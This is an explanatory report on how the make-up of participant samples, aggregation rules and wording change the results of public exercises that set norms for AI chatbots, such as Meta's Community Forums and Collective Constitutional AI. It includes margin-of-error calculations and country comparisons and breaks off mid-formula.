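# Evidence that sample composition changed the outcomes of AI norm-setting exercises

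## What these exercises decide and how a sample can change the result

A norm-setting exercise is any procedure that asks people how an AI system should behave, or which of several AI behaviours is better, and turns their answers into a result. AI companies use these exercises to decide what their chatbots may do, and researchers use them to learn what the public wants or which model people prefer. They range from 15 minutes on a website to a weekend of moderated discussion. Organisers can't ask everyone, so they determine, deliberately or by default, the sample composition, which is the shares of different kinds of people (by country, age, sex, politics and so on) among those whose answers count.

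A different sample might have changed an exercise's percentages without changing its result. Working out whether the result would also have changed requires a few terms and some simple arithmetic.

### Three kinds of result

Some exercises produce a list of principles, and each candidate principle is either included or left out. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The statements with the broadest agreement went into a constitution, a written list of principles that developers use to train or judge an AI model.

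Other exercises rank AI models. Participants talk to the models and give preference ratings, either by scoring answers or by choosing between them. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) compared 28 models this way. Each model's score was its expected points in a round-robin tournament against the other 27, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie.

An exercise can also end in a model trained on people's ratings. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), for instance, makes a model more likely to give the answers raters preferred and less likely to give those they rejected. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to train separate copies of the same models on ratings from different social groups, then scored the copies' answers for toxicity and emotional awareness.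 The result is a measured difference in the copies' behaviour, rather than an approved principle or a winning model.

Every exercise uses an aggregation rule to turn many individual answers into one result. The rule may be a majority, a plurality (the most votes, even if fewer than half), an average score, or a ranking.

These exercises recruit participants in different ways. A representative sample is one that organisers recruit or weight to match a population on stated traits, and the choice of traits matters. Huang and colleagues matched theirs to US adults on age, gender, income and geography. They could not match on race because they depended on the demographic data of the survey company they hired. They also screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI. A volunteer pool consists of people who respond to an open website or call, without quotas. LMArena, a public leaderboard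 that ranks models by its visitors' votes, relies on a volunteer pool. After collecting answers, organisers can use post-stratification to reweight them so that group shares match those of the population.

### Group shares and thresholds

Suppose a rule passes with more than half the votes. If group *g* makes up a share $w_g$ of the sample and supports the rule at rate $s_g$, overall support is

$$S=\sum_g w_g\,s_g$$

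Take an invented example. Group A supports a rule at 60% and group B at 35%. In a sample split evenly between them, support is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 35 = 47.5%, and the rule fails. If group A supplies 70% of the sample, support is 52.5% and the rule passes. The tipping point lies where 35 + 25*w* = 50, so the rule passes only when A exceeds 60% of the sample. More generally, with support *a* in one group, *b* in the other and a threshold *t* between them, the more favourable group needs a share above

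$$w^{*}=\frac{t-b}{a-b}$$

Overall support is a weighted average, so it always lies within the range from the least to the most favourable group. Changing the mix of groups can therefore reverse a majority only if some groups are above the threshold and others are below it. If 52% of group B had supported the rule, no mixture of A and B could have defeated it. A rather poor sample may also do little damage, because the effect depends on the gap between the groups. Replacing B members with A members in a tenth of the sample raises overall support by a tenth of that gap, which is 2.5 points here. If the groups were only 8 points apart, the same replacement would raise it by 0.8 points.

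All this treats each group's support as fixed, which is a simplification. In an exercise with discussion, people persuade one another, so a group's support may depend on who else is in the room. The members of a group who take part may also differ from those who stay away. For example, if the B members who sign up are unusually keen on technology, their support for the rule might be 45%, against 35% among all of B. Post-stratification to the correct even split would then give 52.5% support and the rule would pass, although support in the whole population is only 47.5%.

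The same arithmetic applies to rankings, one pair of models at a time. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case with three models and two language groups. English speakers prefer model 1 to both other models and model 2 to model 3, each time by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers have the same preferences, except that they prefer model 3 to model 1 by 80% to 20%. When the votes are pooled, model 1 beats model 2 whatever the mix of speakers, but it beats model 3 only if English speakers make up more than half of the sample.

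### Level, order and reversal

A shift in level changes the size of a majority or a score but not the outcome, as when support for a principle drops from 70% to 58%. A change in order moves models up or down a ranking, but the same model stays first. A reversal changes the outcome, so that a different principle passes or a different model comes first. Differences between trained models are shifts in level, unless somebody uses the scores to choose among the models.

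People can disagree about many individual answers without changing the final ranking. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared expert and crowd annotators on 2,885 items from MultiPref, a collection of paired model answers, counting only items on which each pool was unanimous. The pools chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these items but produced the same ranking of six models, apparently because most of the disagreements cancelled out. Switching pools typically moved a model's win rate by 1.9 points, which matters only when two models have similar win rates. One neighbouring pair, 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance of swapping. Longer leaderboards contain more close pairs, and Jha calculates that shifts of the same size would displace at least one model in a ranking of ten with probability 0.86, and almost certainly at least one in a ranking of twenty. A stable short ranking is therefore weak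 evidence that the choice of raters does not matter.

### Sampling error

Two samples drawn in the same way from the same population will also disagree a little. This variation is sampling error, and a reported split between groups has to exceed it before it needs any other explanation. For a proportion *p* among *n* people, the standard error in San Jose State University's *Inference for a Proportion* is

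$$SE(p)=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and about 95% of samples land within two standard errors of the true figure. For the difference between two groups, with support *a* among $n_A$ people in one and *b* among $n_B$ people in the other, the squared standard errors add up:

$$SE(a-b)=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n_A}+\frac{b(1-b)}{n_B}}$$

LibreTexts' *Difference of two proportions* specifies that this second formula holds when the answers are independent within and between the groups. That is normally true of men and women in one survey, but not of two options competing for the same people's votes, because a person who votes for one can't vote for the other. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* puts the margin of error for one candidate's lead over another at about twice the margin for a single candidate's share.

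The table gives 95% margins in percentage points (1.96 standard errors) at 50% support, where sampling error is largest.

| People in each group | Margin for one group | Margin for the difference between two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±13.9 |
| 200 | ±6.9 | ±9.8 |
| 400 | ±4.9 | ±6.9 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±4.4 |

In the earlier example of the invented rule, the sample has 600 people from group A and 400 from group B. The gap between the groups is 25 points, with a standard error of about 3.1 points, so the groups clearly disagree. But the overall result is exactly 50%, with a margin of about 3 points either way, so another sample with the same composition could pass or reject the rule by chance. A claimed reversal therefore needs checks on both the gap between the groups and the distance of each overall result from the threshold.

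These margins are best read as minimums. According to *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the margin of sampling error applies only where every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection, which excludes opt-in online surveys. YouGov and Prolific, which supplied the participants for several well-known norm-setting exercises, both run panels that people choose to join. Weighting also widens the margins, and they don't include errors caused by badly worded questions or by missing people the survey could not reach.

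### Four ways to test for an effect

The easiest design compares subgroups within one sample. It supplies the $s_g$ in the formula, but a gap between subgroups does not by itself change the result, which also depends on the shares and the threshold. Traits also overlap, so if younger participants are more often Democrats, an apparent age gap may be a political one. Petrova and colleagues address this with a statistical model that estimates adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics simultaneously.

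Redrawing samples from one dataset tests the effect of sample composition more directly. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) drew many small panels from a larger set of ratings, used each panel's ratings to choose a model, and measured how well that choice suited other people. The questions and aggregation rule stay the same across draws, and repeated random draws of the same size show how much results vary from sampling error alone. However, a redrawn panel cannot include anyone who was not recruited for the original dataset, and its members never talk to each other.

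Other researchers run the same exercise on separate samples, which tests the whole procedure instead of a simulation of it. In a Deliberative Poll, for example, organisers survey a recruited sample, have it discuss the issues with briefing materials and experts, and survey it again. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on one that Meta held with independently recruited samples in four countries. More things vary at once in a real exercise than in a simulation, including the language, the course of the discussions and who accepted the invitation. Some differences will also appear by chance. Four countries and 38 proposals allow 228 comparisons between pairs of countries, and about eleven of these would pass the usual 95% threshold for statistical significance even if the countries did not differ at all.

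Training copies of a model on different groups of raters can show whether a difference between the groups carries over into the finished model. Ali and colleagues gave the copies they compared equal numbers of ratings, so that none had more data to learn from. The method compares extremes, though, because each copy learns from only one group. A developer who raised the share of women among its raters from 50% to 60% would presumably see much less than the full difference.

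### What else can produce a difference

Sampling error is the most obvious rival explanation for a split between samples, and conversation topic is another. When participants choose their own subjects, groups may rate a model differently because they asked it different things. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, if men ask about aliens more often and GPT-4 has little information about them, men will appear to dislike GPT-4. Participants in the study by Petrova and colleagues also chose their own topics. Ali and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing every rater's material from one fixed set of prompts and answers. That set covered only gender-related themes, so their findings may not carry over to other subjects.

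Translation can affect international comparisons, because a proposal can sound stricter in one language than in another. Ali and colleagues translated their material into German with the machine translation service DeepL and had a native speaker check that the meaning matched. Kirk and colleagues recruited only English speakers, which avoided the need for translation, but outside the English-speaking countries such a sample is unlikely to be typical of the local population.

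The aggregation rule can determine whether composition matters. Huang and colleagues used software to group voters by how similarly they voted, which produced two opinion groups. They then multiplied the two groups' rates of agreement with each statement, rather than counting a simple majority. A statement needed a product of about 0.723 to enter the constitution, roughly what 85% agreement in both groups would yield. If A and B from the invented example were the opinion groups, the statement would score 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.21 and fail whether A made up a tenth of the sample or nine tenths, because group size does not directly enter the product. Composition could still affect the result by changing how the voters cluster.

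Rankings also depend on the counting method. Leaderboards commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which fits a single strength score for each AI model to all the pairwise votes. Khalaf and colleagues point out that a model can beat every rival head to head and still not rank first under this method. They tried two alternatives on LMArena votes grouped by prompt language. The first, a maximal lottery, chooses a model at random, with probabilities set so that no rival is expected to beat the choice in the pooled votes. It gave all the probability to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second, a variant that protects the worst-served language group, spread the probability over four models.

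## National samples compared in Meta's Community Forums

In Meta's Community Forums, samples of the public discuss questions about the company's products and rate proposals. Since 2023, Meta has held several forums on AI, each using the same agenda in more than one country.

The ratings do not bind Meta. Broxmeyer's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* describes them as public feedback that complements advice from experts, academics and other stakeholders. Below, a "majority" therefore means only that more than half of a country's participants supported a proposal. Chang and colleagues use the word the same way in their analysis of the 2023 forum.

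### Recruitment and controls in 2023

Over a weekend in October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in a Deliberative Poll on how AI chatbots should behave. Meta chose the countries, all of which have many Meta users. Participants met in small groups by video and talked only to people from their own country, in their own language, so there were four independent deliberations. They also answered two surveys, in which most items used a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

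YouGov recruited the participants from its online panels in several steps.

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Interested in taking part | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited to deliberate | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Turnout among those invited | 31.7% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 40.6% | 38.9% |
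| Controls who finished | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |

About a third of the people interviewed were interested, and YouGov divided them into an invited group and a control group, which completed only the two surveys. The deliberators made up 9.5% of those interviewed.

YouGov then weighted the answers by raking, which adjusts the weights repeatedly until the sample matches several population figures at once. It matched each sample to the population on education and on the joint distribution of age and gender, and in the US also on race and region. It did not weight for experience with chatbots, and about 60% of participants in each country had already used ChatGPT or something similar, less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

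Chang and colleagues checked whether the people who attended already had unusual opinions by comparing their ratings of 36 proposals before the event with the controls' ratings. The two groups differed significantly on one proposal in the US, two in Spain and three in Brazil, which is about what chance would produce, but on 13 in Germany. German participants were more wary than controls of romantic uses of chatbots (an average of 3.77 against 4.83) and of letting chatbots personalize answers with data such as a user's online activity (4.04 against 4.98). They also had a higher opinion of scientific sources and of bodies such as the World Health Organization.

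Chang and colleagues consider these differences small because both German groups were on the same side of the scale each time. That seems a little generous. On online activity, the German participants were 0.94 points below their own controls and 1.14 points below the American participants, so much of the gap between the two countries may reflect which Germans attended. Attendance can't explain the whole gap, because the four countries were in the same order among the controls as among the participants, with control averages of 7.09 in Brazil, 6.07 in Spain, 5.54 in the US and 4.98 in Germany.

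The check also can't show whether interested people differ from the two thirds who declined at the start, because the controls, like the participants, had said they were interested. Chang and colleagues describe the results as generalizable to each country's population. Comparing participants with the people who declined would have been a better test of that claim.

### Where the four countries split

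Participants rated 36 items individually, not counting a multiple-choice question about how often a chatbot should identify itself. After deliberation, 28 of these items had the same result in all four countries, either a majority in every country or a majority in none. The table lists the other eight.

| Support after deliberation (%) | Brazil | Spain | US | Germany | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
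| Use data such as the user's online activity to personalize | 65.0 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Draw perspectives from the country where the chatbot was created | 77.4 | 47.9 | 57.7 | 51.4 | 29.5 |
| Let people use chatbots "in any way they desire within legal bounds" | 63.7 | 47.5 | 41.8 | 47.3 | 21.9 |
| Design chatbots to be humanlike | 48.2 | 53.7 | 43.4 | 39.6 | 14.1 |
| Keep entertainment chatbots within their persona | 47.9 | 56.2 | 58.3 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
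| Allow offensive answers if users are informed | 49.7 | 50.8 | 50.7 | 41.9 | 8.9 |
| Prefer edgy answers in chatbots meant for amusement | 49.3 | 55.8 | 49.3 | 47.7 | 8.1 |
| Allow offensive answers from joking characters | 45.7 | 49.2 | 52.7 | 44.8 | 7.9 |

With samples of this size, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points for one country and about 7 for the difference between two. In each of the first four rows, the largest gap between countries is 14 to 33 points, which is too large for sampling error to plausibly explain. But a reversal requires one country to be clearly above 50% and another clearly below it, and this is true of only two of the eight proposals.

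One is personalization from online activity, where Brazil and Spain are above the threshold by 15.0 and 8.5 points, and the US and Germany are below it by 6.6 and 17.9. Each distance exceeds that country's margin of error. The US result is the least secure, but it would still hold if weighting had widened its margin by a third. The other is use within legal bounds, where Brazil is 13.7 points above the threshold and the US is 8.2 below. Spain and Germany are too close to the threshold to place on either side.

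The other six splits are weaker than they look. Brazil and Spain are almost 30 points apart on drawing perspectives from the chatbot's country of origin, but Spain's 47.9% is not statistically distinguishable from 50%. On humanlike design, Germany and the US clearly lack a majority, but Spain's 53.7% majority is within its margin of error. Spain and the US narrowly passed the proposal to allow offensive answers to informed users and Brazil narrowly did not, with all three within 1.1 points of each other. Support does seem to be lower in Germany, where it is 8.9 points below Spain's. That gap exceeds the usual margin for a single comparison (6.8 points), but not a margin that allows for the six possible pairs of countries (about 9.2).

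The countries also differed in which proposal they supported most, which a simple majority doesn't show. Chang and colleagues asked about seven ways of choosing the perspectives a chatbot presents. Brazilians most supported presenting the perspectives of the country where the chatbot was created (77.4%), 15 points ahead of any other option. In the other three countries, the most popular option was citing the user's local media and national organizations, even when this conflicts with the chatbot maker's values. An organiser who adopted only the most popular option would have adopted a different principle in Brazil than in the other three countries.

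The margins of error are calculated as if people answered independently, which is doubtful once they have debated in the same small groups. This hardly matters for personalization, because the countries already differed before the discussions began: 69.6% in Brazil, 56.5% in Spain, 46.6% in the US and 32.6% in Germany.

The second is that people in some countries may agree more readily with whatever a survey proposes. In Brazil, 65.0% supported using online activity and 61.2% supported the opposite policy, standardized answers that don't rely on user data, so at least a quarter of participants must have supported both. German support for standardized answers was lower, at 57.0%, even though Germans were much less keen on using online activity. The 33-point gap therefore probably overstates the difference in opinion. Translation may also have contributed. But an organiser who counts the answers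 without adjusting them will get different results in the two countries, whatever the reason.

### A single rule for four countries

Nobody pooled the four samples, and a company could give each country its own default setting. But some decisions have to be the same everywhere, and for those the choice of countries could matter a great deal. Suppose Meta had given each country equal weight and adopted personalization from online activity if average support exceeded half. The average is

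$$\frac{65.0+58.5+43.4+32.1}{4}=49.75$$

and the proposal fails by a quarter of a point. Weighting by the number of participants instead gives 49.2%. The margin on the equal-weight average is about 2.4 points either way, so this is effectively a tie, and the same calculation on the answers from before the deliberation gives 51.3%.

Dropping one country breaks the tie in either direction.

| Countries in the pool | Average support | 95% margin |
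|---|---|---|
| All four | 49.75% | ±2.4 |
| Without Germany | 55.6% | ±2.8 |
| Without the US | 51.9% | ±2.8 |
| Without Spain | 46.8% | ±2.8 |
| Without Brazil | 44.7% | ±2.7 |

A forum in Brazil, Spain and the US would have approved the proposal, and one in Germany, Spain and the US would have rejected it, both by more than sampling error. A forum with only Brazilian and German participants would have approved it if more than 54.4% were Brazilian, according to the threshold formula. The margins of error don't account for Meta's choice of countries, because they cover only the chance of drawing different participants within each country.

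The verdict depends just as much on the aggregation rule. In the US, 43.4% supported the proposal and 38.3% opposed it, while the rest were in the middle or didn't know. If a proposal passes whenever supporters outnumber opponents, the US result changes from rejection to approval, and Germany is the only country to reject the proposal. The US pass isn't secure, because the lead of 5.1 points is smaller than its margin of error of about 9. The four-country pool passes easily under this rule, with 49.75% in favour and 33.1% against. Averaging the 0–10 ratings has much the same effect, with the US at 5.07, just above the midpoint, and the pool at 5.40.

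Wording had nearly as large an effect as nationality. When the proposal included the user's permission, support rose by 26 points in Germany and 27 in the US, and a majority in every country supported it, from 58.4% in Germany to 83.2% in Brazil. An organiser who had asked only that version would have reached the same result in every country, despite the large differences in support.

### Proposals with the same result everywhere

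Of the 28 items on which the countries agreed, 21 had majority support in all four countries and seven had majority support in none. The table shows the range of support across the four countries in rounded percentages.

| Subject | Majority in all four countries | No majority in any country |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Peer-reviewed science or major press (65–84); globally recognized authorities (65–84); the user's national organizations (51–69) | |
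| Perspectives | International organizations, even if they conflict with local views (55–63); national organizations, unless they breach human rights or marginalize groups (61–70); local organizations on the same condition (57–68); local media and national guidance, even against the maker's values (62–75) | National organizations whatever their human rights record (30–44); local organizations likewise (27–46) |
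| User data | Past conversations, if the user is informed (74–84); the same, if the user can also delete them (78–88); online activity with permission (58–83); standardized answers without user data (57–65) | Past conversations without informing the user (25–38) |
| Tone | Predictable answers from information chatbots (75–76); user control over predictability (69–75); inoffensive by default (66–73) | Offensive answers from assistants (33–41) |
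| Scope | Task-based chatbots keep to their task (52–68) | |
| Human likeness | As humanlike as possible, if the user is informed (52–63); responding to emotional cues, if informed (61–76); drawing out the user's deepest thoughts, if informed (56–71) | As humanlike as possible without informing the user (15–24) |
| Relationships | Friendly companionship only (73–78); help with human relationships only if the other person knows (52–62); the same preference on a scale between telling and not telling (63–71) | Any use including romance, if the user is informed (37–38); help with relationships without the other person knowing (18–29) |

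Most of this list concerns disclosure or consent. In every country, only a minority supported the use of past conversations or humanlike design when the user was not told, but a majority supported each when the user was told. Choosing a different country from these four would not have reversed those results. Only two proposals drew majority opposition in all four countries: making a chatbot as humanlike as possible without informing the user, and helping with a relationship without the other person knowing.

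Some of the agreement is uncertain because five of the 21 majorities are within sampling error of 50% in at least one country. For example, only 51.7% of American participants supported humanlike chatbots even if the user is informed. With different samples, one or two proposals would probably move between this table and the previous one.

### What discussion changed

Support for humanlike chatbots in Spain rose from 37.7% before the deliberation, the lowest of the four countries, to 53.7% afterwards, the highest. About half of the 16-point rise matched a fall in opposition, and the rest came on balance from people who had been undecided or in the middle. Over the same weekend and with the same briefing topics, support rose by 4.0 points in the US and 0.7 in Brazil, and fell by 2.3 in Germany.

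The published control comparison doesn't include that exact question, but it does include humanlike design with the user informed. There, the average rating rose by 0.90 among Spanish participants and by 0.20 among Spanish controls, so most of the change seems to come from taking part. It is much less certain that a second Spanish sample would change in the same way, because each country deliberated only once and an articulate expert or a few persuasive participants could have influenced many others. Spain also had the most proposals on which participants changed significantly more than controls, with 11 compared with eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the US.

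Deliberation sometimes narrowed the differences between countries. Support for using informed chatbots in any way, including for romance, ranged across countries from 25.7% to 37.6% before deliberation and from 36.6% to 37.7% afterwards. Most of the narrowing came from Germany, where support rose by 11.5 points as fewer people answered "don't know". German opposition stayed at about 50%.

The multiple-choice question on disclosure is a better example because the countries' top choices differed at first. Before the event, the most popular option in the US was for a chatbot to identify itself with every response (33.6%), while the other three countries preferred a notice at registration. Afterwards, registration was the top choice in all four. Its lead was small in Spain (45% against 43% for periodic reminders) and the US (39% against 37%), so a plurality vote in fresh samples might well have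 produced a different winner.

Summaries across countries can hide such differences. Broxmeyer, reporting the findings for Meta, wrote that the deliberations increased agreement with using past conversations as long as people are informed. The four-country average rose from 73.8% to 77.7%, but the increase came from Spain and the US. Support fell by 0.4 points in Brazil and 2.6 points in Germany.

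### Differences within countries

The analysis also compares men with women, different age groups, and people who had and had not used chatbots, but these figures don't fit the country tables. For example, Chang and colleagues give support for humanlike design in Brazil after deliberation as 62.7% among men and 48.8% among women. The sample was split almost evenly by sex, so overall support should be about 56%, but the country table has 48.2%. The 56% does match the average rating, which was 5.59 out of 10. The figures from before the event match in the same way (59.9% and 52.7%, with an average rating of 5.64). The subgroup "percentages" therefore seem to be average ratings multiplied by ten, not shares of supporters. If so, a 20-point gap means two points on the 0–10 scale and can't be used in the threshold formula.

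The gaps between men and women still suggest where sample composition could matter. Brazil had the smallest gaps, the largest being 14 points on humanlike design. German men were 20 points or more above German women on the three proposals allowing offensive answers, and discussion barely narrowed those gaps. American men stayed about 20 points above American women on the proposal about using chatbots in any way, including for romance. In Spain, the gap on that proposal shrank from 19 points to 12, mainly because women moved towards the men's position.

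Age divided Americans most. Before the event, participants aged 44 and under were 20 to 40 points more favourable than older participants to proposals on romance, any legal use and help with human relationships. Discussion reduced these gaps only slightly. Young people were not consistently more permissive, though. In Spain, those aged 18 to 24 shared the over-54s' dislike of offensive chatbots.

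The national samples had very different ages, which could explain some of the difference in their views. About 68% of the Brazilian participants were under 45, compared with 38% of the Germans. If people under 45 in both countries were 20 percentage points more likely than older people to support personalization from online activity, age would account for about 6 of the 33 points between Brazil and Germany. Even a 40-point difference between the age groups would account for only 12.

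Chatbot users were generally more permissive than non-users, especially in the US, where they were about 20 points more favourable to humanlike design and 20 to 30 points more favourable to unrestricted use and to help with relationships. The weights did not adjust for chatbot use, so a sample with too many users would overstate support. If 30% of American adults had used a chatbot, rather than the 60% in the sample, correct weighting would lower average support for unrestricted use and help with relationships by 6 to 9 points. The gaps mostly narrowed with discussion, so the error would be smaller afterwards.

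### Five more countries in 2024

In October 2024 Meta and Stanford repeated the exercise in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, this time on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering. One aim was to extend public input beyond the Global North, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports 887 participants. In their April 2025 analysis, Chang and colleagues also report 1,033 controls and again treat the countries as independent deliberations.

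The published summaries focus on what the five countries had in common. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a brief from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, covers 19 proposals. Participants preferred agents that let users choose what the agent remembers over agents that remember by default. They also wanted to know when an agent was responding to their emotions, and were more comfortable with an agent's help in relationships if the other person knew about it. These preferences closely resemble those all four countries shared in 2023. Meta also reports that participants preferred agents tailored to their culture or region over standardized ones.

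CDDRL also reports that gender did not significantly or consistently influence the ratings, unlike in 2023. However, these samples were less than half the size of the earlier ones. With about 90 men and 90 women per country, a difference in support of less than roughly 15 points would usually go undetected.

The countries did differ in their general view of AI. After deliberation, 88.7% of participants in Nigeria, 87.8% in Turkey, 83.9% in Saudi Arabia and 83.1% in India thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, compared with 63.8% in South Africa. If the samples were roughly equal in size, the gap between South Africa and the others is well outside sampling error. The countries differed in the size of the majority, however, not in whether there was one, and the question was about attitudes to AI rather than rules for it.

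Comparing the two forums gives some idea of how the choice of countries can affect results. The equal-weight average after deliberation was 67.9% in the 2023 forum and 81.5% in the 2024 forum. The forums were a year apart and covered different topics, so the countries don't explain the whole difference. But in 2023, averages for individual countries ranged from 54.4% in the US to 81.7% in Brazil, and most of the 2024 countries were near the top of that range.

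### The United States and India in 2025

The sharpest national reversal comes from a November 2025 forum on AI wearables, mainly glasses that can record and interpret the wearer's surroundings. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reported on 261 participants in India and, in a companion report, on 319 in the US.

| Support after deliberation (%) | India | US |
|---|---|---|
| Governments decide how people use AI glasses in public | 74.1 | 38.9 |
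| People decide for themselves in public | 71.4 | 67.9 |
| Companies decide in public | 53.3 | 23.9 |
| The AI assistant decides in public | 50.0 | 19.6 |
| No rules in public | 37.0 | 24.3 |
| Governments decide at work and school | 70.5 | 36.0 |
| Workplaces and schools decide for themselves | 79.6 | 80.4 |
| Glasses choose what to capture but ask first | 76.1 | 46.0 |
| Glasses capture only when the user directs them | 81.2 | 85.5 |
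| Glasses always process and capture on their own | 39.4 | 16.0 |

A large majority in India supports government control in public places, but clearly less than a majority in the US does. The gap is 35 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The result for workplaces and schools is similar. The countries agree on the most important design question, with over 80% in each wanting the user to decide when the glasses capture anything.

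If only the most popular rule for public places counted, India would have picked governments and the US would have picked individual choice. That reversal is less secure, because the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports only a slight Indian preference for governments, of 2.7 points. That preference also emerged only during the event. Indians had previously favoured individual choice by 73.3% to 64.9%.

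Some of the gap between the countries again looks like a difference in how readily people agree in general. Participants could support all five options for public places, and on average Indians supported 2.9 of them and Americans 1.7. Average support per option was therefore 22 points higher in India, so perhaps 13 of the 35 points separating the countries on government control are specific to government. Averaging ratings would have the same weakness, but asking people to rank the options would avoid it.

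The Indian sample's representativeness is also debatable. The lab describes it as representative of the general population, but 61.8% of participants were men, 45% had a degree and only 17.6% lived in rural areas, where most Indians live. Ratings did not differ significantly between urban and rural participants, but with only about 46 rural participants, the comparison could have missed a difference. Before the forum, participants and controls had similar opinions in India and differed on only two proposals in the US.

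In the two US forums, the share of participants who saw a positive impact from AI after deliberating fell from 54.4% in 2023 to 47.2% in 2025. This drop of 7.2 points is just within the 7.4-point margin of error (the lab's text gives the drop as 9.7 points, but its table supports the smaller figure). Before deliberation, the share fell further, from 49.8% to 38.2%, which is more than sampling error would explain. In India, two samples drawn 13 months apart gave almost identical figures after deliberation, 83.1% and 82.3%.

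In the same month, Stanford ran an industry-wide forum on AI agents with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash, with 503 participants from the US and India. Most of the results in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* are common to the whole forum. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to those uses with safeguards such as approval before a final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants in both countries preferred culturally tailored agents, and wanted the agent to ask users about their norms instead of guessing from location or language. A developer that can follow that preference may not need to settle a disagreement between countries with one pooled vote.

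## Public samples asked to write or judge principles

Participants in Meta's forums rated proposals that other people had written, but the American participants in Collective Constitutional AI both wrote and rated proposals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the project in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs public consultations on AI. The project produced a constitution of 75 principles and a small model trained on it.

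### Recruitment and the familiarity screen

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited the 1,002 participants. According to Huang and colleagues, the organisers had considered other routes, including social media advertisements, their own networks and groups such as Black in AI. Any of these would have produced a sample closer to a volunteer pool.

The screen for familiarity with AI admitted only people who had both discussed generative AI or ChatGPT with friends or family in the past month and read news articles about it in the past four months. In a pilot without the screen, confused participants had submitted off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not bias the sample too much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having recently talked and read about it, so the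 screen probably excluded well over 42% of adults. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes the sample as "roughly representative", which seems about right for the four traits that the organisers matched but not for experience with AI.

Screening for familiarity with AI matters only if people who know AI well want different rules. Some evidence suggests they do. In a US survey by Anthropic, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, against 70% of those who didn't use it at all. Worry about job loss is only indirect evidence of how people want chatbots to behave, but the American chatbot users in Meta's 2023 forum were also more permissive than non-users. If support for a rule differed by the same 16 points between people familiar and unfamiliar with AI, and the screen excluded 60% of adults, the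 sample would misstate public support by almost 10 points.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

Participants used Polis, an open-source platform that shows people one short statement at a time and lets them agree, disagree or pass. They had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement of their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes each. (The published average of 34 per person appears to be the number of votes per statement.)

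The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were duplicates, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, leaving only 275. Some removals were judgement calls. For example, it rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because no constitution could give the model that ability.

Polis's standard clustering method then divided the voters into two opinion groups, which had 708 and 386 people before the organisers removed invalid participants. Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by the product of the two groups' agreement rates, a score called group-aware consensus.

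The researchers worked down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This set the cut-off at 0.723. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to a model, which left 75 principles.

Because the number of ideas was fixed in advance, a sample that agreed more readily with everything, as some national samples in Meta's forums seemed to, would have raised the cut-off instead of lengthening the constitution. Sample composition could affect the result only by changing the order of the statements.

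The organisers also wrote 21 seed statements to start the voting. Huang and colleagues think these made little difference to the outcome, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. They may be right about the voting, but a comparison of the lists shows that at least nine of the 75 principles contain a seed statement, either nearly word for word or merged with participants' versions. Five of the nine came from seeds modelled on Anthropic's constitution, so the organisers' seeds account for a small part of the overlap between that constitution and the public one. None of the eight seeds the organisers had labelled potentially controversial entered the public constitution, although a differently worded principle on conspiracy theories did.

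### How much a second sample would have changed

Each participant saw only a fraction of the statements, so the scores rest on far fewer than 1,002 votes. Even if every vote went to a statement that survived moderation, each had about 139 on average, roughly 90 from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. For agreement rates *a* and *b*, the standard error of the product is approximately

$$SE(ab)=ab\sqrt{\frac{1-a}{a\,n_A}+\frac{1-b}{b\,n_B}}$$

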